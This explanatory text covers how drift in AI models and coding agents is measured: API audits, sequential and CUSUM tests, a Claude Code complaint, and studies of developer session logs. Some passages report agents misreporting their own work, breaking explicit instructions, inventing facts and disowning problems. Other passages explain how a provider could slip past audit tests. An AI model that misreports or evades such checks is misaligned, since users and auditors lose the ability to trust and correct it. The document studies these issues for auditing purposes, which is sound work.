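Ma and colleagues compared solved and unsolved runs on 13 features for 119 configurations. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when solved runs tend to have lower values. Solved runs were shorter in 111 configurations and longer in only four.

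Error rate had no consistent relation to success. Solved runs had fewer errors than unsolved runs in 47 configurations and more in 48. In another analysis, running a test after editing, which developers often recommend, was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33. More errors or more testing in a new agent version therefore doesn't by itself show whether the agent has become better or worse.

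Ma and colleagues argue that errors can show that an agent is persistently repairing its work in a scaffold built around short cycles of editing and testing, and that it is lost in a scaffold that allows long exploration. They treat the near-even split between positive and negative associations with success as direct evidence that the signal has opposite meanings. The split is weaker evidence than that, because a signal unrelated to success in every scaffold would also split about evenly by chance.

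$I^2$ gives better evidence. It is the share of the variation between configurations that exceeds sampling noise, and it was 69% for error rate. With about 500 runs per configuration, chance shifts the correlation by roughly 0.05, so an $I^2$ of 69% implies real differences of about 0.08. The meaning of the signal probably does vary between configurations, but only slightly. Some of the variation may come from task difficulty, because each configuration solved a different set of tasks.

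The researchers then tested whether knowing the scaffold helps predict how a feature relates to success. For run length, the scaffold explained 64% of the differences between configurations and the model family explained 10%. This comparison favours the scaffold, because 43 scaffold labels can fit far more noise than six family labels. When the researchers shuffled the scaffold labels, the labels still explained 33% on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of 20. The 64% for run length is well above that level. Six of the other 12 features also pass the test against shuffled labels, but by much less. Error rate, at 36%, does not pass, so the data don't show that the scaffold is what changes how errors relate to success.

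### What archives cannot settle

The archive that Ma and colleagues used contains only 74 of the 792 possible combinations of scaffold and model family, and 36 scaffolds appear with a single family. Statistical adjustment depends on the few models that ran in several scaffolds. Estimates for the missing combinations rest on the assumption that scaffold and model effects add up in the same way there.

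Archives are also selective because developers submit their best configurations, often after adjusting the prompt to suit the model. If a team tries ten prompts with a new model and publishes the runs from one, the archive shows how the model behaves with a prompt chosen to suit it. Those runs may be little help in predicting what would happen if a user switched to the new model and kept the old prompt. Configurations that work poorly are the least likely to appear, though they might reveal the most about how a model can go wrong.

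Analysts also filter the runs they study. Zhao and colleagues dropped about 43,000 runs that were too short to label. If a new model often finished a task in three or four steps, this filter would remove those runs and make the model look more like its predecessors.

Model family is also correlated with release date. The oldest models in the A-B-D study include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3 models, while many of the newest come from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. A correlation with release date therefore partly reflects differences between companies. Comparing models within one family avoids this but leaves only a handful of models, each differing from the last in training data, training methods and perhaps size. In the SWE-rebench archive, Claude Opus 4.7 printed chosen ranges of lines far more often than Opus 4.6 did on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. The new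 model is the likely cause, but we can't tell from the runs which part of its training produced the change.

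## Repeated audits and drift statistics over time

Public archives usually record which model produced each run. Someone who uses a hosted model through an API (an interface for sending requests from software) may know less, because the provider can change what it serves under a model name without announcing it. Outsiders can still detect such a change by running the same test through the API at different times.

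### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early audit of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the same prompts on eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. OpenAI offered the versions as fixed snapshots, so the study compares two points in time and can't show when a change happened between them or whether it happened all at once.

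The result that attracted most of the attention came from the paper's first version, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores zero, although neither can recognise a prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite.

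Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the headline figures became 84.0% and 51.1%. The table lists primes and composites separately, with the figures for composites derived from the other two rows.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| all 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

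The June version gave nearly the same answer to every question, which scores about 50% on a balanced test. The March version looks much better, but its 70.4% accuracy on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it called almost every composite number prime.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to rule them out as primes. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that answered "composite" for numbers ending in an even digit or a 5, and "prime" for all others, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. Even the revised figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4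 could test whether a number was prime, or that it later lost the ability.

GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, however. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Asking for reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points but changed the June version's by 0.1 points.

This change in habit also reduced accuracy on a task where always giving the same answer scores lower. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The March version scored 27.0% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so the missing reasoning steps could account for the whole drop.

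Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in initial training, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change. They see no evidence in the study that capability was lost. In a talk that October, they said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). They also accept that software built around the old prompt may break, so the distinction is of little help to its users.

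The response to this criticism came mainly in the revised paper, which adds composites, acknowledges that the June version of GPT-4 was biased towards answering "composite", and notes that others had reported similar findings. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia also confirmed that the paper doesn't suggest OpenAI made GPT-4 worse on purpose. When the paper appeared, Zou told Fortune (2023) that its main message was that such drifts do happen, and the evidence supports that more modest claim.

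### When a change of format looks like a change of ability

Formatting caused a similar problem in the programming test, which had 50 exercises. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March.

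One of the eight tasks used an agent whose scaffold, from the open-source library LangChain, let the model search Wikipedia to answer questions that required several facts. With GPT-4, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while with GPT-3.5 it fell by almost 9 percentage points. In one March run, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not write it in the format the scaffold required, so the scaffold returned an error. Much of GPT-4's improvement may therefore have come from following the required format more often.

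The study also shows how to measure within-version variation, by running each version twice on the same questions. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

### Checking which model an API serves

An API may also serve a different model from the one its provider advertises. Many companies host open models such as Meta's Llama, and some reduce costs by quantising them, which means storing their weights at lower precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that compares an API's replies with those of a trusted copy:

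1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the API and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar any two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets, and compare it with the values that arise when both sets come from the trusted copy.

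The same test can detect drift if saved replies from an earlier date replace those from the trusted copy. In simulations, it detected quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a small change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, each serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover old models and a single summer.

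Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper declares this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, so either these endpoints didn't use it or the test missed it.

### What can trigger the test and what can escape it

The test checks whether two sets of replies follow the same distribution, which isn't quite the same as checking whether they come from the same model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider trying to avoid detection by mixing replies from a large Llama model with replies from a quantised copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the replies, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

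With smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the quantised copy. The median of 77.4% is much higher, although both papers used 25 Wikipedia prompts and the same similarity measure. But that median also covers watermarking and coarser quantisation, which may be easier to detect. A provider could also recognise a well-known benchmark and send only those prompts to the genuine model.

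Cai and colleagues also argue that differences in inference software, the programs that run a model on a server, can produce false results. They cite the large distances that Gao, Liang and Guestrin measured between providers of the same model, but those distances may exist because some providers altered the model. A separate experiment supports the claim more directly. With settings that always pick the most likely next token, replies from several API services didn't exactly match those from a local copy on any of 100 prompts. However, small numerical differences can cause such mismatches without changing the distribution much, so the result doesn't show how often honest providers would fail the test.

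Even a single system can give different replies to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times, again with no random choice of tokens. The paper's own method relies on most tokens still matching. A verifier with the model's weights and the provider's random seed, the number that determines its random choices, can work out which token should come next at each step. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but it requires the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

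Differences between providers can affect agents directly. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. A team that moved its agent to another provider could therefore see a different mix of actions even with the same model name and scaffold.

### Why testing every day causes false alarms

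Suppose that nothing changes, and an analyst runs a separate test each day at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $k$ days is

$$1-0.95^k$$

If an analyst tests for drift every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% after a week, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days, assuming the tests are independent. They aren't independent if the analyst compares every day's runs with the same saved baseline, and an unrepresentative baseline can cause false alarms day after day.

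The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each of 30 daily tests to about 0.17%. But the analyst has to choose the number of tests beforehand, and a small, lasting change may never meet that threshold on any single day. Pooling each day's runs with earlier ones gives more power, but testing the growing total at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches still gives a false alarm about 19% of the time.

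### A test that can run continuously

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, present a test that an analyst can check after every prompt. It uses the betting idea behind e-values, described earlier with DISCO, and works as follows:

1. Send a new prompt to the baseline model and the current one.
2. Give each reply a score between 0 and 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity. Call the scores $b_t$ and $b'_t$.
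3. Use a small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier scores, to bet on how the two scores will differ.
4. Update the gambler's wealth $W$, which starts at 1:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

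Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the amount of change the analyst will accept. If $\epsilon$ is zero and the network outputs 0.1 for the baseline's score and −0.1 for the current model's, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. Seventeen such prompts in a row would take the wealth from 1 to about 22, enough to trigger an alarm.

If the models behave alike, the two network outputs are equal on average, so the expected factor is 1 whatever the network has learned. The wealth is then not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The 5% bound therefore applies to the entire audit, however long it lasts and whenever the analyst decides to stop.

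The tolerance works in a similar way. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models' behaviour as the largest average gap, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)-\phi(b')]$, over all permitted networks $\phi$. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is at most $e^\epsilon$, so the expected factor is still at most 1.

### The toxicity and translation studies

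In the first study, Richter and colleagues took three models with seven to eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and removed their safety training in stages, producing ten altered copies of each. They used prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies and scored the replies with an automatic classifier. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original in almost 80% of attempts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

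They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks to see whether this affected its toxicity. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. With this tolerance, the test detected all five retrained models. One of them, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, had become more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

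At higher tolerances, the test sometimes gave an alarm for a model whose estimated distance was within the limit. For one model, this happened in 3 of 24 repeats at two settings. If the false alarm rate were actually 5%, three or more alarms in 24 repeats would occur about 12% of the time, so the guarantee may still have held. The limit was also an estimate.

In the translation study, the researchers tested whether Llama 3 and Aya 23, a model built for many languages, differed by more than a change of prompt would explain. They set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. The examples raised Llama 3's average translation score from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test detected the large difference between the two models in nearly all of 32 attempts after only 100 prompts.

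Basing the tolerance on a familiar change is a practical way to choose a margin, because 0.0038 means little on its own. But the test can detect only behaviour that someone has found a way to score, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed for isolated behaviours that general prompts don't bring out.

The baseline for a hosted agent may no longer be available, so to use it there the analyst would also have to record baseline runs in advance and use each one only once to keep the data independent.

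### Finding when a change began

The betting test suits a comparison with a version that stays the same during the audit. If an agent changes halfway through, the wealth may already have shrunk and has to recover before it can trigger an alarm. Factories have long had a similar problem with machines that gradually go out of adjustment. The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, deals with this problem by never letting the running total fall below zero.

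Suppose an analyst runs an agent every day on 50 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. It normally solves 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. To watch for a decline, the analyst updates

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+30-x_t-2)$$

where $x_t$ is the number of tasks solved on day $t$. The 2 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The analyst raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches 14, about four standard deviations.

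| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 28 | 33 | 29 | 30 | 25 | 27 | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The alarm comes on day 10. A separate test each day would have missed the decline, because a single result has to be 23 or lower to be significant at the 5% level. By a standard approximation, these settings produce a false alarm about every 600 days and take five or six days on average to detect a lasting loss of five tasks per day. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Unlike the betting test, a CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

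Change-point analysis estimates when a change happened in a completed series. The simplest version divides the series at each possible point in turn, computes the average on each side, and adds up the squared differences between the daily results and their own side's average. In the example, the total is 84.1 with no division and 21.6 with a division after day 5. No other division brings it below 40, so day 6 is the best estimate of when the decline began.

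An ordinary test of days 1–5 against days 6–10 would overstate the evidence, because the analyst chose that split after seeing the results. A permutation test corrects for this by shuffling the days and finding the best split again after each shuffle. Only 0.8% of the possible orders of these ten results contain a split as clear as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This test isn't reliable if servers are busier on weekdays or the analyst runs the agent at different hours. Anthropic's engineers, for example, saw success rates vary with the time of day. Knowing the date of a change can help an analyst match it to a release or an outage, but several things may have changed on the same day.

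### How much a daily tracker can detect

A public tracker might run a coding agent on 50 new tasks each day. If the agent solves 60% of them, the 95% interval for one day's result is about 14 percentage points either way. Pooling a week of results reduces this to about 5 points, and pooling 30 days to 2.5. A drop of 8 points from one day to the next is therefore well within normal variation, even if it coincides with users' complaints.

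Using the same 50 tasks every day reduces the noise, because task difficulty no longer varies from day to day. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the agent always succeeds or always fails on 56% of the tasks and has an even chance on the other 44%. The daily interval shrinks to about 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting 5-point drop, the tracker would need about two weeks of results before the drop and two weeks after it. With new tasks each day, it would need about a month on each side.

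However, the narrower interval applies only to those 50 tasks. Repeating a fixed set also makes it easier for a provider to recognise the audit, and the tasks may later appear in a model's training data. Auditors can compromise by keeping some tasks fixed, regularly replacing the rest, and reporting the two groups separately. The scaffold's version and settings also have to stay the same across audits.

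### The Agent Stability Index

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines many measurements into a single score for monitoring, over time, systems of several agents that work together through long series of interactions. Rath uses "agent drift" to mean a gradual decline within such a series, which can occur without a new release. An audit that starts each run afresh would not detect this decline.

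The index is a weighted average of 12 measurements, each on a scale where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| response consistency | 0.30 | meaning of outputs, reasoning paths, match between confidence and accuracy |
| tool use | 0.25 | choice, order and settings of tools |
| coordination | 0.25 | agreement between agents, efficiency of handovers, keeping to assigned roles |
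| behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | output length, new types of error, human interventions |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The software then computes the index over moving windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Averaging so many measurements can hide a serious change in one of them. For example, the human intervention rate has a weight of one third of 0.20, or about 0.067. If the index starts at 0.94 and that measurement falls from 1 to 0 while the others stay the same, the index falls only to 0.87, which doesn't trigger an alarm. No single measurement can lower the index by more than 0.10. Separate CUSUMs for the most important measurements would detect such a change sooner and show which measurement had changed.

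Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. This figure uses a threshold of 0.85, while the detection rule uses 0.75. Rath uses a third threshold, 0.70, to select the cases to sort into types of drift. All three thresholds are fixed and don't account for how far the index falls by chance in a stable system.

More importantly, the median of 73 interactions comes from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models and projected how such systems might behave over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. The timing of drift in a simulation depends on the simulation's assumptions, so the median is not evidence of how soon or how often deployed agents drift.

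The same applies to the fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% (reported p < 0.001). In a simulation, a small p-value reflects only the modelled difference and noise. Rath's suggested remedies, such as adding examples of the agent's early behaviour to its prompt, reduced drift by 52% to 82%, but only within the same simulation. Testing them properly would require long series of interactions with real agents, some with the remedies and some without.

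## What session logs from deployed agents show

Session logs record the work people give an agent, whereas a repeated audit measures the agent on tasks an auditor chose. A session is one continuous exchange between a user and an agent, and it can contain many instructions and hundreds of tool calls. The log also shows when the user interrupted or corrected the agent. Most benchmark runs can't show this because they don't involve a user.

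The drawback is that nobody controls who uses the agent or what they ask for, and either can change while the agent stays the same.

### The complaint about Claude Code

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public GitHub page. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had experiences similar to hers. Her evidence was an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are passages where the model reasons before it acts.

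In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the engineer Ben Vanik published the full text of the analysis and explained that Claude had produced it from his data. The logs seem to come from his work alone, on four projects between 30 January and 1 April, although TechRadar calls it the company's analysis. They can therefore show what changed for him, but they aren't a sample of Claude Code's users, despite the large number of tool calls.

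The main measure is reads per edit, the number of file reads divided by the number of file edits. The report also counts edits to files the agent had not recently read, user interruptions, and visible self-corrections such as "oh wait".

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
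| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

A count by tool name can miss files that the agent reads through shell commands. But a broader ratio of research to changes also fell, from 8.7 to 2.8, so the agent probably hadn't just switched to another way of looking at code.

Another measure, stop-hook violations, has a weaker basis. Users can attach scripts called hooks to events in Claude Code, such as the agent's attempt to stop, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vanik's hook searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, including "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "existing bug". If it found one, it blocked the stop and told the agent to keep working. The report gives a total of 173 violations in the 17 days after 8 March, about ten a day, and none before.

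The zero probably means that the hook didn't exist yet. Vanik's report describes the hook as unnecessary in the earlier period, with each phrase added after a specific incident. It also records six occasions before 8 March when the user had to correct the agent for disowning a problem, and 13 afterwards, so the behaviour already occurred before that date. A fair comparison would search the old transcripts for the same phrases. The violations listed by category add up to 149, but those listed by day add up to 176.

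### Estimating the hidden thinking

Claude Code began hiding the text of thinking blocks in these logs on 5 March, and by 12 March none of it was visible. Each block still had a signature, a string of characters stored beside the text. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the text. The report uses this correlation to estimate the length of the hidden text. Its figures imply a fixed ratio of about 2.65 signature characters to each character of thinking.

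| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters |
| late February | 720 characters |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters |
| from 12 March | 600 characters |

The report treats hiding the thinking text as part of the decline in quality. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that this changed only the display, not the thinking itself. The report's own estimates are consistent with his reply. Thinking had already become much shorter while users could still read it, and its estimated length rose slightly, from 560 to 600 characters, after the text was hidden.

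Cherny did not deny that the model was thinking less, and he named two changes that would have affected its thinking. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude Code made "adaptive thinking" the default, letting the model decide how long to think. On 3 March, the default effort setting for Opus 4.6 became medium. Users could override both defaults.

His reply also gives a reason to doubt the estimate. He explains that hiding the text avoids producing thinking summaries, which suggests that users had been reading summaries. If so, the signature's length may depend on the summary's length, and the estimate would be wrong if summaries had become shorter relative to the thinking. The correlation also comes only from blocks with visible text, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it holds for hidden ones.

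### What else changed in those weeks

The weekly figures make it possible to compare the fall in reads per edit with the dates of known changes.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | adaptive thinking by default, with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | medium effort by default; text hiding begins |
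| 9 March | 2.2 | text hiding complete |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The largest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before any of these changes. The 21.8 figure covers only three days, so it may reflect what Vanik was doing then. The next clear fall came in the week after adaptive thinking became the default, which fits the theory that less thinking led to less reading. But a new model launched at the same time, and the earlier sessions may have used an older one. The report doesn't separate the results by model.

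The amount of work also grew. The report's percentages imply that the first period contained only about 1,160 edits and 16,000 tool calls, or around 1,200 calls a day. The second had about 4,700 calls a day and the third about 6,100. Vanik reports that he ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. With more sessions running at once, he may have given each less guidance. Some may also have been at a stage that needed more editing and less exploration.

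Subagents, helper agents that a main agent starts for part of its work, made 26% of March's requests to the model. If a subagent read a file and reported back, the main agent could edit that file without a read appearing in its own log. This may have inflated the share of unread edits, depending on how the analysis joined the logs, which the report doesn't explain. The hook also changed the scaffold, since it forced the agent to continue when it would have stopped.

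Missing logs make another of the report's comparisons unusable. The report counts 1,498 model requests in February and 119,341 in March, and it attributes this 80-fold rise partly to wasted effort by the agent. But it also counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

The evidence that tool use changed still holds after Cherny's reply, because the logs record reads and edits whether or not the thinking is visible. Thinking probably did get shorter in February, since Cherny named two causes for it. But his reply does rebut the claim that hiding the thinking made the agent worse. A link between shorter thinking and less reading remains plausible, but one engineer's logs can't establish it, especially since the model, the settings and the work all changed over the same period.

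Cherny's later comment about five sessions from another user provides some evidence for that link. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user had picked out these five sessions as bad, and reported similarly poor results after turning off adaptive thinking. Anthropic later traced some of the wider complaints to a bug that discarded the model's earlier thinking during a session.

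### Developers' corrections in 20,574 sessions

A larger collection of sessions reduces the influence of any one person's habits. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers agreed to make public between January and April 2026.

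The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or object to its actions. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes it found. In a second pass, it discarded those the log did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell by about 0.00026 a day, or roughly 0.12 over the 15 months. This is a large fall, given that the average over the whole collection was 0.132 in code-editor sessions and 0.051 in command-line sessions. However, most command-line sessions came late in the period. If their share of messages had grown from zero to 80%, the overall rate would have fallen from 0.132 to 0.067 without any improvement in either setting.

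Tang and colleagues guarded against this problem by repeating their analysis of the kinds of misalignment for each setting separately. The most common kind, breaking an explicit instruction, made up 38% of all episodes, and its share rose significantly in both settings. The share of episodes in which the agent misreported its own work also rose in the combined data, but the rise wasn't significant in either setting alone. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (27%) than in editors (20%), so the growing number of command-line sessions may account for part of the combined increase.

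A rising share of episodes involving broken instructions also doesn't mean that agents broke instructions more often. If episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while that share rose from 30% to 45%, episodes involving broken instructions would fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 messages.

The measure counts only mistakes that someone objected to in the chat, so it depends on developers as well as agents. It misses small errors that developers fix by hand. If developers began reviewing less of their agents' output, the rate would fall even if the agents made just as many mistakes. Changes in the agents are hard to trace because SpecStory doesn't record which model was in use, and about 70% of the editor sessions don't identify the agent either.

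Problems also tended to recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. An ordinary regression doesn't account for this dependence, so the very small p-values for the trends probably overstate the evidence.

### How the work changed in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people to show how much a task mix can change in seven months. A language model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. In a check against automatic records, over 90% of the sessions that the model classified as creating or changing code contained code changes.

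| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| operating software | 14% | 21% |
| writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

An agent writing a report will probably read and test less code than one fixing a bug, so this shift in tasks alone could have changed the average behaviour in the logs.

The code-fixing tasks also changed, so comparing only those sessions would help only partly. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27% across all tasks and by about 32% for fixing tasks. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that people were bringing larger or harder bugs by April.

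Users also affect how much an agent does. Claude took about five actions per prompt in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 where the user seemed to be an expert. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the scale's four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw gap of 140%.

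To study how expertise affects success, Anthropic compared users with different levels of expertise in the same month and broad occupational group, doing the same kind of work, of similar value, on the same subject. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of expertise, but comparing users within a month can't show change over time. To study a new version, an analyst would have to compare sessions from before and after it arrived, keeping the work and users similar. Success rates rose over the seven months for people in software jobs and for others. Better models, different tasks and more practised users could each explain the rise.

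Controlling for expertise could also bias a comparison of versions. The language model rates users' expertise partly by whether they correct Claude or Claude corrects them. If a new version makes fewer mistakes, its users have less to correct and may appear less expert, although they are the same people. A better control would be something recorded before the release, such as how long each person had used the product.

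The data contain only about 1.7 sessions per person, so they offer little chance to follow the same people over time. They also leave out automated use, where software starts the agent without a person taking part. If companies moved routine repairs into automated systems, fixing would become a smaller share of the recorded sessions even if agents did more of it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coding tasks moved from its chat service to its API between November 2025 and February 2026, which changed the mix of work in the chat logs.

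### Release dates as natural experiments

A natural experiment uses an outside event to approximate a controlled comparison. A model's release can be that event because the developer chooses the date, and most users' work should be similar the day before and the day after. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing the code changes that agents committed while an older model was available with those they committed after its replacement arrived.

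The comparison should include everyone who was using the agent, whether or not they switched models. Suppose 50 users succeed in 80% of their sessions and another 50 succeed in 60%. A new model is released that is no better than the old one, and 40 of the stronger users and 10 of the weaker ones switch to it. The new model's users then succeed 76% of the time and the old model's users 64%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by who switched. The average over all 100 users is 70% both before and after the release, which correctly shows no effect.

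If the new model does help, the overall average understates the benefit to those who use it, because not everyone has switched. When users have similar numbers of sessions, an analyst can correct for this with

$$\text{effect on switchers}=\frac{\bar y_{\text{after}}-\bar y_{\text{before}}}{s}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average outcome over all users and $s$ is the share who switched. If half the users switch and the overall success rate rises by 3 points, the estimated benefit to switchers is 6 points. This holds only if nothing else changed at the same time and the release had no effect on people who kept the old model.

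People who switch to a new model early probably differ from the rest. They may follow news about models more closely, have problems the old model couldn't solve, or have more money to spend. There is some evidence that people choose models to suit their work. In an article on Anthropic's usage data, The Decoder reports that paying users of its chat service chose Opus, the most capable option, for 55% of coding tasks but only 45% of educational ones. It also reports that people who had used Claude for longer were about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for their tasks and other differences. Neither finding measures when people switch models, but the same habits could easily affect that too.

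Even a comparison of all users can mislead if people save difficult tasks for a new model or spend the first few days testing it. Leaving out the first few days reduces the problem. Analysts can also subtract the change over the same dates among users of a product that did not get the new model, which removes the effects of holidays or a general server slowdown. Repeating the calculation for dates without a release shows how large a change to expect from ordinary variation.

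The launch of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code is harder to analyze because adaptive thinking arrived at the same time, so a comparison around that date would measure their combined effect. The change to medium effort on 3 March is a cleaner test because it altered the default setting for an existing model. Claude Code displayed a message that let people decline the change, so the analyst should again compare all users before and after it, rather than those who accepted it with those who declined.

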